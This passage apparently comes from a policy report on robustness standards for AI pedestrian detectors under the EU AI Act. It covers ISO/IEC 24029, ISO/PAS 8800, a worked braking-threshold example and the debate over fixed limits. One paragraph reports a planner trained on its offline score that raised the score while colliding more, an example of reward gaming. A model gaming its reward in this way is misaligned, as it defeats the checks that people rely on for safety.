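The new parts may not be ready in time. Standards for high-risk systems missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to a European Parliament briefing summarised in the Cypriot newspaper Politis (*Σε πλήρη εφαρμογή η Πράξη της ΕΕ για την ΤΝ*). In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work and announced that the public enquiry on EN 18286, a quality-management standard, would start within weeks. A year later, EN 18286 became the first harmonised standard under the Act, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). At the same pace, the robustness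 part would have to enter its public enquiry around the end of 2026 to be usable by December 2027.

Even a finished standard may not set a minimum performance level for perception. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the accuracy part is "not specific to any particular sector", so it is unlikely to limit how many pedestrians a detector may miss. Another draft on Luxembourg's list, prEN 18281, covers evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems and will probably matter more to developers of detectors.

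### Three kinds of method in ISO/IEC 24029

Part 1 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series (ISO/IEC, 2021) groups ways of assessing the robustness of neural networks into statistical, formal and empirical methods. It is a technical report, so it informs developers but does not set requirements, and the same is true of its European adoption, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023).

Statistical methods run the network on a sample of data and calculate a score, such as the ImageNet-C score, ideally with a confidence interval. Empirical methods rely on trials, observation and expert judgement. For example, Jiang and colleagues drove towards a dummy in artificial rain.

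Formal methods prove that a property holds for every input in a defined region. CEN and CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* covers how to "select, apply and manage" them. Certified accuracy from randomized smoothing serves a similar purpose, but its guarantee is only probabilistic.

One formal technique calculates the range of values that each unit of the network can take. Suppose an input *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6. One unit computes *x* + 0.1, another passes *x* on unchanged, and the network answers "pedestrian" if the first value is larger. The first value is always larger by 0.1, so the answer is always "pedestrian". But a program that records only the ranges, 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.6, calculates that the difference lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so it can't prove that the answer stays the same. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that the network is unstable. More precise techniques also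 record how the units depend on each other, which takes more computing time.

A formal proof also needs a mathematical description of the inputs it covers. This is easy to write for small pixel changes, such as "every pixel value within 8 steps of the original", but nobody has an exact formula for all wet streets at dusk. Formal proofs can therefore support at most part of a car's safety case.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires in road vehicles

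ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals with AI in road vehicles and builds on two older standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults, such as a broken circuit, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera that can't see far enough in fog. A learned detector mostly causes the second kind, since it can miss a pedestrian while every component works as designed.

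Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers derive safety requirements for the AI component from those for the whole vehicle. They also specify what the training and test data must contain, analyse the causes of errors, and monitor the system after release. They combine the results in an assurance argument, the kind of structured case that Sämann and colleagues had in mind and that KI Absicherung, the project behind ScrutinAI, worked towards. The specification has no general pass mark for detectors, so developers must derive their own.

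### From a hazard to a threshold

Suppose a manufacturer wants to approve a camera-based pedestrian detector for automatic braking in a city at up to 50 km/h, day and night, in dry weather and rain. The figures in this example are invented, but the stopping-distance formula is the one Vassilev and colleagues used.

| Step | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car hits a crossing pedestrian because it detected them too late |
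| Requirement | At most one such collision in 10 million hours of driving |
| Metric | Share of encounters in which detection comes too late to stop |
| Threshold | At most 1%, with 95% confidence |
| Representativeness | Test encounters match the places, light and weather of the operational design domain |

The threshold for late detections follows from the requirement. If a car may have only one collision with a crossing pedestrian in 10 million hours, and has to brake for one every 10,000 hours, then only one in 1,000 encounters may end in a collision. A camera working alone may thus be late in at most 0.1% of encounters. If a radar catches 90% of the pedestrians whom the camera detects too late, the camera may be late in 1% of encounters. If the radar catches only half, the limit drops to 0.2%. The manufacturer therefore needs evidence of how the radar performs in the situations where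 the camera fails, because the radar may perform much better on average.

The metric needs to specify how far away the car must be when it detects a pedestrian. At 50 km/h on a wet road, a car travels 6.9 metres during the system's half-second reaction time and another 40 metres while braking, so it needs about 47 metres to stop. An encounter in the rain therefore counts as a success only if the detector finds the pedestrian at least 47 metres away and doesn't lose them again. No detector could pass this test for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead, so these cases need a separate requirement, such as a lower speed beside parked vehicles.

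By the rule of three, the manufacturer needs 300 independent encounters without a late detection to support the 1% limit, and 1,500 for a 0.2% limit.

The weakest step is usually the claim that the test represents the operational design domain. Suppose a much larger test gives these rates of late detection, and the manufacturer applies them to two cities:

| Condition | Late detections | Share of encounters, city 1 | Share of encounters, city 2 |
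|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 0.2% | 60% | 40% |
| Day, rain | 0.5% | 20% | 15% |
| Night, dry | 1.5% | 15% | 30% |
| Night, rain | 6.0% | 5% | 15% |
| Weighted average | | 0.75% | 1.5% |

The same detector meets the 1% limit in city 1 but not in city 2. Even in city 1, where the average is within the limit, the rate on rainy nights is 6%. The manufacturer could improve the detector or exclude rainy nights from the operational design domain, which would lower the average in city 1 to 0.47%. It could also apply the limit to each condition separately, which would take at least 300 encounters per condition, or 1,200 in total.

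The manufacturer can justify the shares in the table by taking them from recorded drives in the city where it will sell the system. It should test on streets that do not appear in the training data, and check after release whether the mix of conditions has changed. Artificially corrupted images cannot replace data from real driving without further evidence. In the comparison by Agnihotri and colleagues, for instance, scores in artificial fog were only weakly related to scores in real fog.

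An mPC of 60 would not work as the metric in this chain, because nobody can calculate from it how often the detector is late at 47 metres. It could still support a narrower claim, such as that a software update has not made the detector more sensitive to blur.

### Arguments over fixed thresholds

If the law set a numerical threshold for robustness, buyers could compare products, and an authority could reject one without having to show that its level of robustness was inappropriate. At present, a provider whose detector is late in 5% of encounters can claim that its test was harder than that of a rival reporting 1%, and nobody can refute this without a common test. A figure is of little use when the company chooses the measure, as with Tesla's claim of a 25-fold improvement, which it published without a baseline.

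Opponents can point out that developers will train their systems to score well on whatever metric approval depends on. When Zhu and colleagues trained a planner using its offline score as the reward, the score improved but the planner had more collisions. A single metric is especially easy to exploit. For example, a developer can raise recall by lowering the detector's confidence threshold, but the car will then brake for false detections such as shadows.

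A fixed limit also becomes outdated as models improve. A maximum mCE of 60 would have excluded even the best of the early networks, ResNeXt-101, which scored 62.2. A few years later, BEiTv2-L scored 28.6, so the same limit would no longer separate good models from mediocre ones.

The more basic objection is that one number for all high-risk perception systems would be too lax for some and needlessly strict for others. In the example above, the acceptable rate of late detections changed fivefold depending on the quality of the radar, even though the camera and the street stayed the same.

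These objections are stronger against a universal threshold than against a common way of measuring. A standard could prescribe how to define an encounter, which conditions to report separately and how to state the uncertainty, while the rules for each product set the limit. Test bodies could make the test harder to game by keeping some test images secret and replacing them regularly.

Fixed limits already work for narrow functions. UN Regulation No. 152, on automatic emergency braking, sets a maximum impact speed for a car that hits a dummy pedestrian in a staged crossing. The limit applies to the braking of the whole car, so a high detection score alone cannot satisfy it. But the prescribed test takes place on a dry surface in good light, so a pass provides no evidence of how the car would brake on a rainy night.

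Whoever sets robustness limits also decides how many missed pedestrians are acceptable. Under the AI Act, standards committees do much of that work. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in how these standards are developed.
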